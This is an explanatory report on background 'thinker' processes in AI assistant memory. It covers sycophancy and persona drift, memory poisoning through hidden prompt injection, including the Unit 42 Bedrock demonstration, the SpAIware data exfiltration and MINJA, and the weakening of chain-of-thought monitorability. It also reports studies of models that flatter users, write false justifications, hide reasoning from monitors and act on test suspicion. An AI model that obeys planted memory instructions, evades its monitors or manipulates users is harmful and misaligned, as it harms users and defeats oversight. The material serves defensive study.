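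The largest of these trials with people is somewhat reassuring but did not measure sycophancy. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for five days. For one group, a program rewrote a summary of the earlier conversations every night and gave it to the chatbot the next day. Compared with people whose chatbot had no memory, this group felt no closer to the chatbot, were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions from it, and rated its replies as equally appropriate. However, the researchers had told the chatbot not to amplify emotions after it did so in a pilot, and five days is a short time for a loop to develop.

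A thinker could also counteract the loop, since it sees more sessions than the responder. *PreCoMem* (2026) describes a user who has passed an English exam and overestimates their ability. Later sessions contain reports that the user struggled to speak at a conversation group and received a teacher's assessment. The system then lowers its confidence in the user's own judgement and recommends easier practice. This is a single worked example, but it shows how a good thinker could use evidence from several sessions.

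### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to give the responder fewer notes, but that also removes useful ones, such as the safety constraints that MIRROR helps models take into account. Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only the notes that closely resembled the request. At their strictest setting, misplaced facts fell from 50% of cases to none and sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%, but the failure rate on requests that needed a note rose from 20% to 97%. Using a language model to select relevant notes did less damage to useful memory but hardly reduced sycophancy, because a belief can be relevant to a question and still be wrong.

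A rule to record facts but not opinions would require the thinker to tell them apart. In tests by Mao and colleagues, Hermes-Agent saved claims in 23% of runs when the user presented them as passing opinions, and the same claims in 74% of runs when the user presented them as notes they had written. A filter based on wording could therefore let in an opinion that sounds like a fact. The rule would also exclude useful opinions, such as a user's view that eating meat is wrong.

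Recording both sides of the conversation seems more promising. Bensal and colleagues replaced mem0's notes with summaries, of about the same length, of what the user and the assistant had each said. Sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and accuracy on a separate memory test rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. A warning that memories might contain misconceptions reduced sycophancy less, to 26.5%, and slightly lowered the memory score. The summary method didn't reconcile old and new information, so it might work less well over many sessions.

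Asking the responder to check its own answer has a similar limit. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested 13 models, reports that such checks can remove stray personal details from a reply but don't remove the deeper tendency to agree with the user.

Once a bad note exists, users need to correct the note itself. In one test by Mao and colleagues, taking back a claim in conversation reduced later failures only from 36.3% to 33.6%. Asking the agent to edit the note reduced them to 30.3%, and telling it to treat all notes as unverified, to 27.8%. Users may soon give up if their corrections don't last. In interviews for *PAIR* (2026), a study of a companion agent, nine participants said their corrections had not lasted or they had eventually stopped making them.

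Developers could also train models to use memory in the ways people prefer, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes. The risk is that people sometimes prefer flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two answers. When users had made a mistaken moral claim, the winning answer was more validating than the losing one 23 percentage points more often than it was less validating. Another data set showed a slight difference in the opposite direction, so the risk depends heavily on whose preferences developers collect and how they ask.

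### How an assistant's character could drift

A thinker's notes can describe the assistant as well as the user. In the home-made system covered earlier, the thinker reads a description of the assistant's persona and writes guidance that goes into the responder's instructions.

Suppose the woman laughs at a joke about burnt rice, and the thinker writes "She enjoys humour". A week later it changes this to "Keep the tone playful", and after a few more rewrites the note reads "I am playful and never nag". The responder might be less likely to repeat a warning about peanuts as a result. Each change looks small, so a reviewer who compares only the latest two versions might miss how much the note has changed overall.

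The raw log is also a weaker safeguard for notes about the assistant's behavior than for facts about the user. If a note wrongly lists her as allergic to all nuts, her own words in the log contradict it. But if a note describes the assistant as never nagging, the responder will probably stop nagging, and the log will then seem to confirm the note.

The evidence for this kind of drift is indirect. Mao and colleagues score whether later answers treat a user's claim as a fact or as the agent's own rule, but only after a single round of note-taking. A training experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows how a harmless description of good character can turn into a preference for agreement. Without mentioning sycophancy, they asked Claude Opus to write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness. The supportiveness rules penalised answers that challenged the user and rewarded ones that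 "validate their views".

The researchers then trained small models on rules that favoured 20 such values and others on rules that favoured their opposites. Models trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for those trained to favour the opposites. The researchers chose the values because they were likely to produce this result, and notes don't change a model's weights as training does. Still, a thinker that writes notes to make its assistant more supportive could also make it agree inappropriately.

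None of these studies followed an assistant's description of itself through repeated rewrites. A direct test would run the same thinker for several months, with and without permission to edit that description, and ask the responder the same difficult questions every week. Until then, developers could keep the original description in a read-only file and check new guidance against it rather than last week's version.

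### Was the assistant thinking between messages?

Suppose the woman asks on Friday, "Have you been thinking about my dinner?" An ordinary chatbot could truthfully say that it does nothing between messages. That answer would be misleading in a system with a thinker, because the thinker worked on the conversation on Monday night. But "Yes, it's been on my mind all week" would be false if the thinker ran for only one minute.

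The responder can read the thinker's notes, but usually not its full reasoning, and it doesn't have the thinker's experience, if there was any. A truthful reply might be, "A background process reviewed Monday's conversation and left a note about your allergy. I can read the note, but I don't remember writing it." This describes the system without settling whether "I" includes the thinker, which may be the same model with different instructions. The notes cannot show whether either process is conscious.

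Notes written in the first person make a responder more likely to exaggerate its feelings. MIRROR's narrative reads like one continuous train of thought, and a responder with "I am worried about her allergy" in its context may repeat the sentence as a report of its own feelings. A lonely user may also hope to hear that the assistant missed them, and a sycophantic responder may say so.

Even the modest reply requires information that many notes lack. The program could add a line to each set of notes that gives the time the thinker started, how long it ran and which records it read. Without that line, the responder can say only that it has notes from earlier and doesn't know when or how they were made. Similarly, if the woman asks why a note says she is allergic to nuts, and the note doesn't cite her remark about peanuts, the responder can only guess at the reason and should say that it is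 guessing.

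## Planted instructions that reach the notes: attacks on memory summaries

The bad notes described so far were mistakes, but an attacker can also plant one deliberately. Prompt injection means hiding hostile instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. It works because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the outside material all reach the model as text in one context window, and the model cannot reliably identify which text it should follow. Memory poisoning means getting false facts or hostile instructions into an assistant's stored notes, through prompt injection or other means. An ordinary injection usually affects only the current session, but a poisoned note can affect every later session that loads it.

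### Why a background thinker changes the risk

Suppose the thinker in the dinner example reads a recipe site overnight, and the site's owner has hidden text there telling assistants to record its sauce as the user's favourite. In a live chat, the woman would know that the assistant had opened the site, and she might notice something odd in the reply. Overnight there is no reply for her to read, and the thinker is looking for things worth keeping. Its note reaches Friday's responder without the page it came from. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* warns developers that after a successful injection, later sessions read the planted content "as trusted memory".

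One advantage of a thinker that can only write notes is that planted instructions cannot make it send an email or make a payment. They can cause harm only after a responder with more tools reads the note.

### The Unit 42 demonstration

In 2025, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated the whole path of planted instructions from a web page to a later session. Their *When AI Remembers Too Much* describes a travel chatbot that could manage bookings and read websites. They built it on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for developers, using Amazon's Nova Premier model and default instructions. They gave each user a separate memory and left Guardrails, Bedrock's optional filter, off.

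Bedrock's memory feature works like a simple thinker. When a session ends, a language model summarises the user's goals and the assistant's actions, and the feature adds the summary to the chatbot's instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to a year. The default instructions tell the summarising model never to forget any detail of the conversation, so the model is poor at filtering out text that doesn't belong in the summary.

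| Stage | What happened | What the user saw |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The user gave the chatbot a link, and it fetched a page containing hidden text | An ordinary reply |
| Summarised | The model included the hidden instructions in its summary as a topic of the session | Nothing |
| Stored | The program saved the summary to the user's memory | Nothing |
| Recalled | Days later, the chatbot booked a trip and also sent the booking details to an outside server | A normal booking |

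The first reply looked normal because the researchers had aimed the hidden text at the summariser and not at the live chat.

Amazon, which reviewed the work before publication, welcomed it but said that developers could easily reduce the risk by turning on Guardrails' protection against prompt attacks. Unit 42 agrees that Bedrock's built-in protections can stop this particular attack, and attributes the underlying weakness to language models in general. The article reports no success rate and no test with the protections on, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells filters for this problem.

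The attacker in this scenario had to persuade the user to share a link. If an assistant checks email in the background, the attacker might only need to send a message.

### From ChatGPT's early memory to planted advertising

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a similar problem in ChatGPT a year earlier, which he describes in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a 2024 post on his blog, Embrace The Red. In May 2024, he told OpenAI that a website could make ChatGPT save false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model-safety issue, not a security concern. In June, he showed that a planted memory could make the Mac app send all later conversations to an outside server. OpenAI blocked that way of sending data in September, but websites could still plant memories. ChatGPT saved these memories during the chat, so the attack did not need a background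 process.

An attacker may not need a web page. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, introduced an attack called MINJA, in which the attacker uses the agent like any other customer. The attacker's questions lead the agent to write records that confuse one patient, medicine or product with another. When a different user asks about the same patient, the agent retrieves those records as examples and repeats the confusion.

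Across three agents running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and the agents then gave the attacker's intended response to 76.8% of the victims' questions. That share ranged from 57% on one set of hospital records to 98.9% in an online shop.

These rates depend on all users sharing one memory, so MINJA is less of a threat to an assistant with a separate memory for each user than to a system like Letta's shared blocks, where many agents read the same notes. The test memories were also nearly empty at the start. On the first set of hospital records, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% when the number of harmless questions rose from 25 to 100, although it stayed above 80% in two other settings.

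Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to poison assistants' memories to promote themselves. Their websites or emails had buttons, typically labelled "Summarize with AI", that opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt combined a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found links in email traffic containing 50 such prompts from 31 companies. All the companies were real businesses, and some gave health or financial advice.

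Microsoft counted attempts to plant instructions but did not measure how many succeeded. Results varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several earlier reports about its own Copilot. But ready-made tools let a company try with little skill, and it may profit even if only a few attempts work.

### Tests on newer assistants

A separate note-writer can be harder to fool than the model that talks to the user. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid text in documents to make assistants save false notes about a user's preferences, beliefs or habits. They compared assistants that write their own notes with assistants that leave note-writing to a separate memory manager, which watches the conversation.

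| Model | False notes saved by the chat model | False notes saved by a separate manager |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% |

The manager saved fewer false notes in every case, but it usually still saved most of them. The surrounding program also made a large difference. GPT-5.5 saved fewer planted notes when the researchers gave it documents and memory tools the way Claude's or Gemini's programs do. One disadvantage of a manager is that it works after the conversation, so a defence that acts only during the chat cannot stop it from saving a bad note.

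The whole attack, from document to changed answer, succeeded 41% to 74% of the time, depending on the model, when a later question was related to the false note, and at most 1% of the time when it was unrelated. A planted note about a brand of sauce would therefore affect the answers mainly when the woman asked about cooking.

*Bad Memory in Agents*, a study of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, found that outside text rarely made these agents overwrite their own memory files, but that harmful text already in the files reliably affected current and later sessions. Such text can arrive by other routes. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* describes a case in which content from a downloaded code project reached Claude Code's persistent memory after the developer approved an ordinary installation.

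A false claim can also enter the notes without any hidden instruction. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, tested OpenClaw, an open-source always-on assistant that checks outside sources at regular intervals in the same session it uses to talk with its user. The researchers had it read posts containing false claims, such as a recommendation for a software version with a known security flaw, along with comments that agreed. Later they opened a new session and asked it for advice on the same subject.

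| Condition | False claim saved | Later advice affected |
|---|---|---|
| The user didn't ask the assistant to save anything | 0% | 0% |
| The user asked it to review the session and save useful findings | 91.1% | 75.6% |
| The same request, but only one of 20 posts was false | 28.9% | 17.8% |

A background thinker has standing instructions to look for useful findings, so it resembles the second and third rows more than the first. The third row is closer to ordinary browsing, and in that row, web search during the later task reduced the effect on advice to 11.1%. All the agents ran on one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a January 2026 version of OpenClaw. Developers later proposed removing some background activity from the session record, but the background checks would still share a session with the user's conversation.

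None of these studies attacked Claude's or ChatGPT's dreaming directly.

### Consolidation can hide an attack or remove it

When a thinker condenses several records into one note, it can easily omit the source of each claim. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, call this "memory provenance laundering". For example, a web page recommends a procedure, and the summary records it as the user's own. A filter that inspects the note then finds nothing suspicious, as *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) also points out.

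The same rewriting can weaken an attack. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, the small model Qwen2.5-3B wrote the notes. Attacks always succeeded when the agent kept the original text, but only 8.3% of the time when it kept condensed notes. Yet 99% of those notes presented outside text as the user's history or as an established procedure. In another set of cases, 87% of attacks still worked after the same model had condensed the notes.

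Consolidation removes a planted note when the thinker judges it unimportant or finds that the evidence contradicts it. If the raw log separates the woman's messages from the web pages the assistant read, the thinker can see that she never named a favourite sauce. But rereading the log exposes the thinker to the planted text again.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, designed a background process specifically to weaken planted notes. Their system, DREAM, is unrelated to the products that offer dreaming. It gives each note a weight from 0 to 1 and chooses notes for the responder by:

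score = weight × similarity to the question

While the agent is idle, DREAM slightly disturbs the numbers that represent each note's meaning and measures how stable the note is. If a note is unusually unstable compared with the rest, its weight shrinks:

new weight = old weight × e^(−λ)

λ rises with suspicion and falls if the note has been useful before. With λ at 0.5, an invented value, five rounds would reduce a weight of 1 to about 0.08. In tests on hospital records, DREAM reduced the success of attacks that use a hidden trigger phrase by more than 95%.

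The method assumes that most notes are genuine, and it measures stability, not truth. A planted note could also be protected if it seemed useful. In the Unit 42 demonstration, the booking succeeded, so an agent that judged its notes by whether tasks were completed might have counted the planted one as helpful.

### Separating outside text from instructions

A program can put markers around outside text and tell the model never to save a memory because of anything inside them. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of false notes without this defense and 4.6% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saved none with the defense, but GPT-5.4 still saved 69.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 78.8%.

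Stronger written instructions without markers cut Kimi K2.6's rate to 6.2%, but it rose to 64.6% when the researchers adapted the attack to those instructions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) likewise concludes that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

Filters that look for attacks also have to avoid blocking harmless requests. When Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag anything potentially risky, it caught 123 of 135 MINJA attacks on one set of hospital records but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions. With a more specific instruction, it caught 131 of those attacks but none of the attacks in the online shop.

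Read-only access can keep planted text out of reference material, but it can't protect the notes, because the thinker has to edit them. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, giving background reading its own session. A separate session would keep outside text out of the live conversation, but the thinker could still pass on a false claim in its notes.

### Reviewing notes and restoring old ones

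In 2024, Rehberger recommended that ChatGPT ask users before saving a memory, according to Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*. Claude's dreaming already offers developers such a review, which works best against obvious instructions. A planted note that a user likes a certain sauce looks like any other preference, so a reviewer has little reason to question it.

Even a careful reviewer may miss a problem that no single note reveals. *MemPoison* (2026) finds that some planted notes do harm only when the agent recalls them together or when a particular situation triggers them. For example, one note might name a shop as the woman's usual supplier, and another might say that she likes repeat orders placed automatically. Each seems harmless alone, but together they could lead the assistant to order from that shop automatically.

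In Managed Agents, Anthropic records every change to a memory store, so once someone discovers an attack, a developer can find a note's earlier text and write it back. Anthropic keeps each version for at least 30 days, and recent versions of existing notes for longer. But if a thinker rewrites a note every night, the last clean version could be gone before anyone notices the attack. Restoring the note also doesn't remove any conclusions that the thinker drew from the corrupted version and saved elsewhere.

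### Recording sources and limiting what notes can trigger

Defenders can use a record of where each note came from to decide which notes to distrust. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows which agent and session produced a memory. This narrows the search, but if the session visited 50 websites, the defender still has to find the one the claim came from.

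Xu and colleagues attach a more detailed record to each note and use it to limit what the note can trigger. The program writes the record itself, so a planted sentence claiming the user's approval has no effect on it. The levels of trust run from unknown sources and outside text up to the user's own history, the user's recorded confirmations and the system's own instructions. When a claim has several sources, it gets the lowest level among them:

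trust in a claim ≤ lowest trust among its sources

Before the agent acts, the program compares this level with the risk of the action. Outside text can support looking something up, but making a purchase, sending an email or changing a password needs the user's confirmation. In the dinner example, a guest's email about shellfish could change the shopping list but could not authorise an order.

No unauthorised high-risk action got through in the main tests, and actions the user had confirmed still worked. The protection depends on correct records. When the researchers forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. When they removed 20% of the source records, the program still blocked every attack, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions went through.

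This defence limits actions far better than it limits advice. A planted recommendation like those Microsoft found can persuade the user to buy something without the assistant making the purchase. The responder could use the source record here too, by telling the woman that its preference for a sauce comes from a recipe site and not from anything she said.

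## Who can read the reasoning: monitoring a background thinker

A record of sources helps people trace a bad note to its origin, but someone first has to notice that the note is bad. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The monitor can be a person or a program, and is often a second language model. A background thinker is harder to monitor than a chatbot because it works when no user is watching and passes on only a short result.

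### Five places to look

Suppose the thinker in the dinner example writes "allergic to nuts" when the woman mentioned only peanuts. A monitor could look for the mistake in five places.

| Place | What it contains | What a monitor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| What the thinker reads | Monday's log, in which she mentions peanuts | What she actually said |
| The thinker's chain of thought | "Some people with peanut allergies react to tree nuts too, so 'nuts' is safer" | Why the note differs from her words |
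| The notes | "Allergic to nuts" | What will reach later sessions |
| The responder's chain of thought | "She is allergic to nuts, so leave out the cashews" | How the note affected the answer |
| The reply | A shopping list without cashews | What she receives |

A monitor that checks only the last two places will find nothing wrong, because the responder drew a sensible conclusion from the note it had. Reading the note as well doesn't help much, since "allergic to nuts" looks ordinary. To find the mistake, the monitor has to compare the note with Monday's log, and only the thinker's chain of thought shows that the change was a deliberate precaution. A developer could then change the instruction that encourages such precautions.

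The thinker's reasoning could also contain a worse motive. If a grocery company ran the assistant, the thinker might reason that the woman spends more when she is anxious about her guests, and leave the note "Mention Saturday's guests when suggesting ingredients". The note would match the log and even look considerate, so a monitor would need to read the reasoning to discover the sales tactic.

Notes also contain far less text than the reasoning behind them. If the thinker writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token note, someone who reads only the note sees 5% as much text, all of it selected by the thinker. A random 5% of the reasoning would be more useful to a monitor. Suppose the reasoning consists of 100 passages of 100 tokens each, and ten of them mention the sales tactic. Five passages chosen at random would include at least one of the ten about 42% of the time. The thinker might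 leave the tactic out of every note, in which case reading more notes wouldn't reveal it.

Experiments support reading the reasoning where possible. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, found that monitors that could read the chain of thought did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only a model's actions. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report that draws on 25 expert interviews, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) consider written reasoning the most informative evidence a monitor has, and actions alone insufficient.

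### Notes as a readable channel

Korbak and colleagues made the general case for this kind of monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). Because some AI systems "think" in human language, people can search their reasoning for signs of an intention to misbehave. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the British institute, acknowledged that some misbehaviour would escape notice. They also warned that the ability to monitor reasoning might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

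A similar argument applies to notes, and in one way it is stronger. Within a session, a model can carry some reasoning forward in its internal computation without writing it down, but a new session starts with none of that. If the weights stay the same and only text in the shared memory carries over, a plan that depends on earlier sessions has to pass through text that people can read. Suppose the grocery company's thinker tries a different sales tactic every week. To build on last week's result, it needs a note of what it tried and how much the woman spent. A thinker that works in short sessions could therefore be easier to oversee than one that runs for months in one session.

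A thinker often has other channels. It may be able to save information in a calendar, a draft email or a database. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes agents at OpenAI that exchanged messages through an internal database. The conversation log is also a channel, because the thinker sees any remark in the responder's replies when it next reads the log.

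The same model with the same instructions may think of the same sales tactic every night, without any note from the night before. The argument therefore covers plans that depend on remembering something, but not habits that come from training or instructions.

Even if notes are the only channel, they have to be accurate to be useful. They can mislead without any intent to deceive, as when the memory products in Kwon's tests recorded a tentative remark as fact. They also have to be in plain language. A thinker with a strict length limit might write "PN−, Thai Sat, sub SF" to record the peanut allergy, Saturday's dinner and the sunflower seeds. A monitor could probably decode this note, but would struggle with hundreds of notes in a changing shorthand.

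The amount of text also limits who can read it. If the thinker in this example runs six times a day, it produces 60,000 tokens of reasoning and 3,000 tokens of notes. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about three hours to read the reasoning and nine minutes to read the notes. One worried user could manage nine minutes a day, but reading the notes for a million users would take 150,000 hours a day, so the reader will nearly always be a program.

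Finally, the notes have to remain text. A thinker could instead pass its internal numerical state directly to the responder, which might save computation and preserve details that a short note loses. The saved model states in Shepard's work already do something similar with documents. But nobody could tell from the numbers whether they stood for peanuts or all nuts. Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, warns that agents that communicate this way could quickly become much harder to monitor. It wants companies to report regularly, with outside verification, how far their models' designs allow such communication.

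### Reasoning that leaves out what mattered

Reading the thinker's chain of thought helps less if it omits what influenced the conclusion. In April 2025, Anthropic tested for such omissions by giving two models hints about the answers to test questions. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, gives the results. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for wrong answers that followed the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

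Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Checking whether the reasoning mentions a hint is only one way to measure this. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps even when they don't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test counted as faithful by other measures. The low rates of mentioning hints therefore don't mean that the rest of the reasoning was worthless.

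A monitor can also detect a problem without a fully faithful account of the reasoning. One stray sentence about the woman's anxiety might be enough to reveal the sales tactic, even if the thinker left out several other influences. For this reason, Guan and colleagues treat monitorability and faithfulness as separate properties. But someone who reads only the notes sees an influence only if the thinker mentions it in its reasoning and then includes it in the notes. If the thinker mentions an influence 25% of the time and half of those mentions reach the notes, the reader sees it 12.5% of the time. The half is an invented figure, but any loss at the second step makes the reader less likely to see the influence.

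Showing a monitor more reasoning can make it miss more violations. In a simulated security test by the British institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's work for violations. It missed 19% of the records with violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, according to Exame. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records, so the result may be peculiar to this test. The institute notes that models from the same family may share blind spots.

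Persuasive but unsound explanations are another possible cause. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that had targeted real people during a security test. The model often reasoned that the people were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. A thinker could save a similar conclusion as a note, such as "this customer is a test account". Later readers would see the conclusion but not the weak reasoning behind it.

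As a precaution, a monitor could therefore compare each note with the log and record a verdict before reading the thinker's explanation. An explanation that changes the verdict would be worth checking again.

### What the 2026 tests found

UK AISI, a British institute, tests new models before their release. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The institute published a shorter account, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the same day.

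One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. It rated difficulty by the estimated time a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra solved problems at the 40-minute level. The best of the models tested earlier had reached about six minutes, according to ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

In another test, the researchers told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. The test shows what models can do on request, and the institute gives no figure for how often they leave content out in ordinary use.

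OpenAI measured a similar ability, which it calls controllability, on more than 13,000 tasks. When the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking altered it as instructed only 1.7% of the time. The rate rose to 16.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% with GPT-6 Astra, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI had described models' poor control over their reasoning as good news for monitoring and found that control fell with further training and longer thinking.

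In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for the causes of the change. The study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. It examines the effects of pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), the model's architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on text that other models wrote. Monitorability is hard to measure directly, so the study measured controllability and the ability to reason without writing instead.

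They found that the ability to reason without writing improves as perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here, p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. If it gave each one a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, and if it gave each one 1/3, its perplexity is 3. Developers want to lower this number because a model that predicts text better is usually more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks all leading developers to publish their own figures.

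Some architectural changes had the same effect. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes a recent change at OpenAI that lets models do more internal computation before producing each token of reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-written training text can instead increase controllability. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable.

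Both measures are indirect. A model that can reason without writing may still write its reasoning down, and Инк reports that in some tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. The institute nevertheless found that newer models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. It still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

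These studies test reasoning within a task, not notes that one session leaves for another, so their percentages don't directly measure how well a monitor can read a thinker's notes. The studies do apply to the thinker's own chain of thought, which is becoming a less complete record of how the thinker reached its conclusions.

The argument for notes as a readable channel still partly holds. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing must save something to carry the solution into a new session. But it may need to save less. If the next model can work out a lot from a few words, a short, innocent-looking note could restart a line of reasoning that neither session writes out.

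The memory studies covered earlier, such as those by Mao and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, provide the closest evidence on notes passed between sessions. They show that notes can distort their sources, but they don't show whether a monitor who reads a note can predict what a later session will do with it.

Developers could test this by adapting the hint experiment. They would give two copies of the thinker the same log, but tell one copy that the woman spends more when she is anxious. Each copy would write notes for a responder to use in later sessions. If the two sets of replies differed, a monitor that saw only the notes should be able to tell which copy had received the hint. If the monitor did no better than chance, the notes would leave out something that affected the user, even if every sentence in them was true.

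Such a test should look like an ordinary night's work, because a thinker that recognises a test might write more careful notes than usual. Exame reports that in one of OpenAI's evaluations, six models wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use of Codex.

### Training pressure on notes

Training can make reasoning less honest even when developers want the opposite. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat on the tests that graded its code. They penalised the model when a monitor found thoughts about cheating in its chain of thought. The model often went on cheating but learned to leave out those thoughts, which had been the monitor's best evidence.

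A developer could make the same mistake with notes by penalising those that look manipulative. This would discourage the grocery company's thinker from writing "She spends more when anxious about guests". The thinker could still write "Mention Saturday's guests when suggesting ingredients", which has the same effect on the woman and looks better to the monitor.

Rewarding a model for writing useful notes could also make the notes harder for people to read. *Memory-R1* (2025), by Yan, Yang and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to train a model that adds, updates and deletes entries in a memory. The reward depends on whether another model then answers questions correctly with the help of that memory, not on whether people can understand the entries. With a tight length limit and enough training, a private shorthand might earn more reward than full sentences.

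Not all training has to make reasoning harder to read. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes improvements that appear as a side effect of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, aim for such improvements directly, without a monitor's judgement in the reward. They reward reasoning for how much it reveals about the model's output, using a quantity called mutual information:

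I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

C is the chain of thought, Y is the output and H is uncertainty in bits. If a model is equally likely to recommend cashews or leave them out, its output has one bit of uncertainty. If its reasoning then makes one choice 90% likely, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has supplied about 0.53 bits.

The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, in one case because the model was trained against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. The same idea might work for notes, with the thinker rewarded when a reader can use its notes to predict the responder's later answers. But a shorthand that only the responder understands could also score well, so the reader used during training would have to be a person or a model that has never learned the shorthand.

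The safest course for now is to leave a monitor's findings out of the thinker's training. Developers would then have to find other ways to correct bad notes, such as changing the instructions. But if a developer keeps revising the instructions until the monitor stops flagging problems, the notes may again merely look better.

### Ways to check a thinker's work

If the thinker and the responder keep separate logs, someone investigating Friday's shopping list has to work out which version of the note the responder used. A single timeline would show when the thinker ran, what it read, what it changed, and which note the responder loaded before it replied. Ordinary code can write this timeline, so it adds little to the computing bill. But the timeline puts the user's messages, the thinker's guesses and the assistant's actions in one place, so a leak would do more harm.

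Reviewing a random sample of the thinker's runs costs less than reviewing all of them. The chance of catching a problem at least once is:

chance = 1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ

Here, f is the share of runs reviewed, d is the chance that a reviewer recognises the problem, and n is the number of runs in which it occurs. If reviewers check 10% of runs and recognise the problem 80% of the time, they have an 8% chance of catching it if it happens once and a 57% chance if it happens ten times. Sampling is therefore good for finding a faulty instruction that affects thousands of users, but it would probably miss a single wrong note about one woman's allergy.

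Running the thinker less often also reduces the work. One run a day instead of six would cut the reasoning in the example from 60,000 tokens to 10,000, if the developer also limits the length of each run. However, urgent news waits longer, as with Duet's periodic checks.

A program can compare every note with the log behind it, which would catch "allergic to nuts" if each note cited its source. The comparison would not catch the sales tactic, because the note about the guests is accurate. A monitor from another developer might avoid some shared blind spots, but can be hard to arrange. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the British institute to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and that the institute found this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

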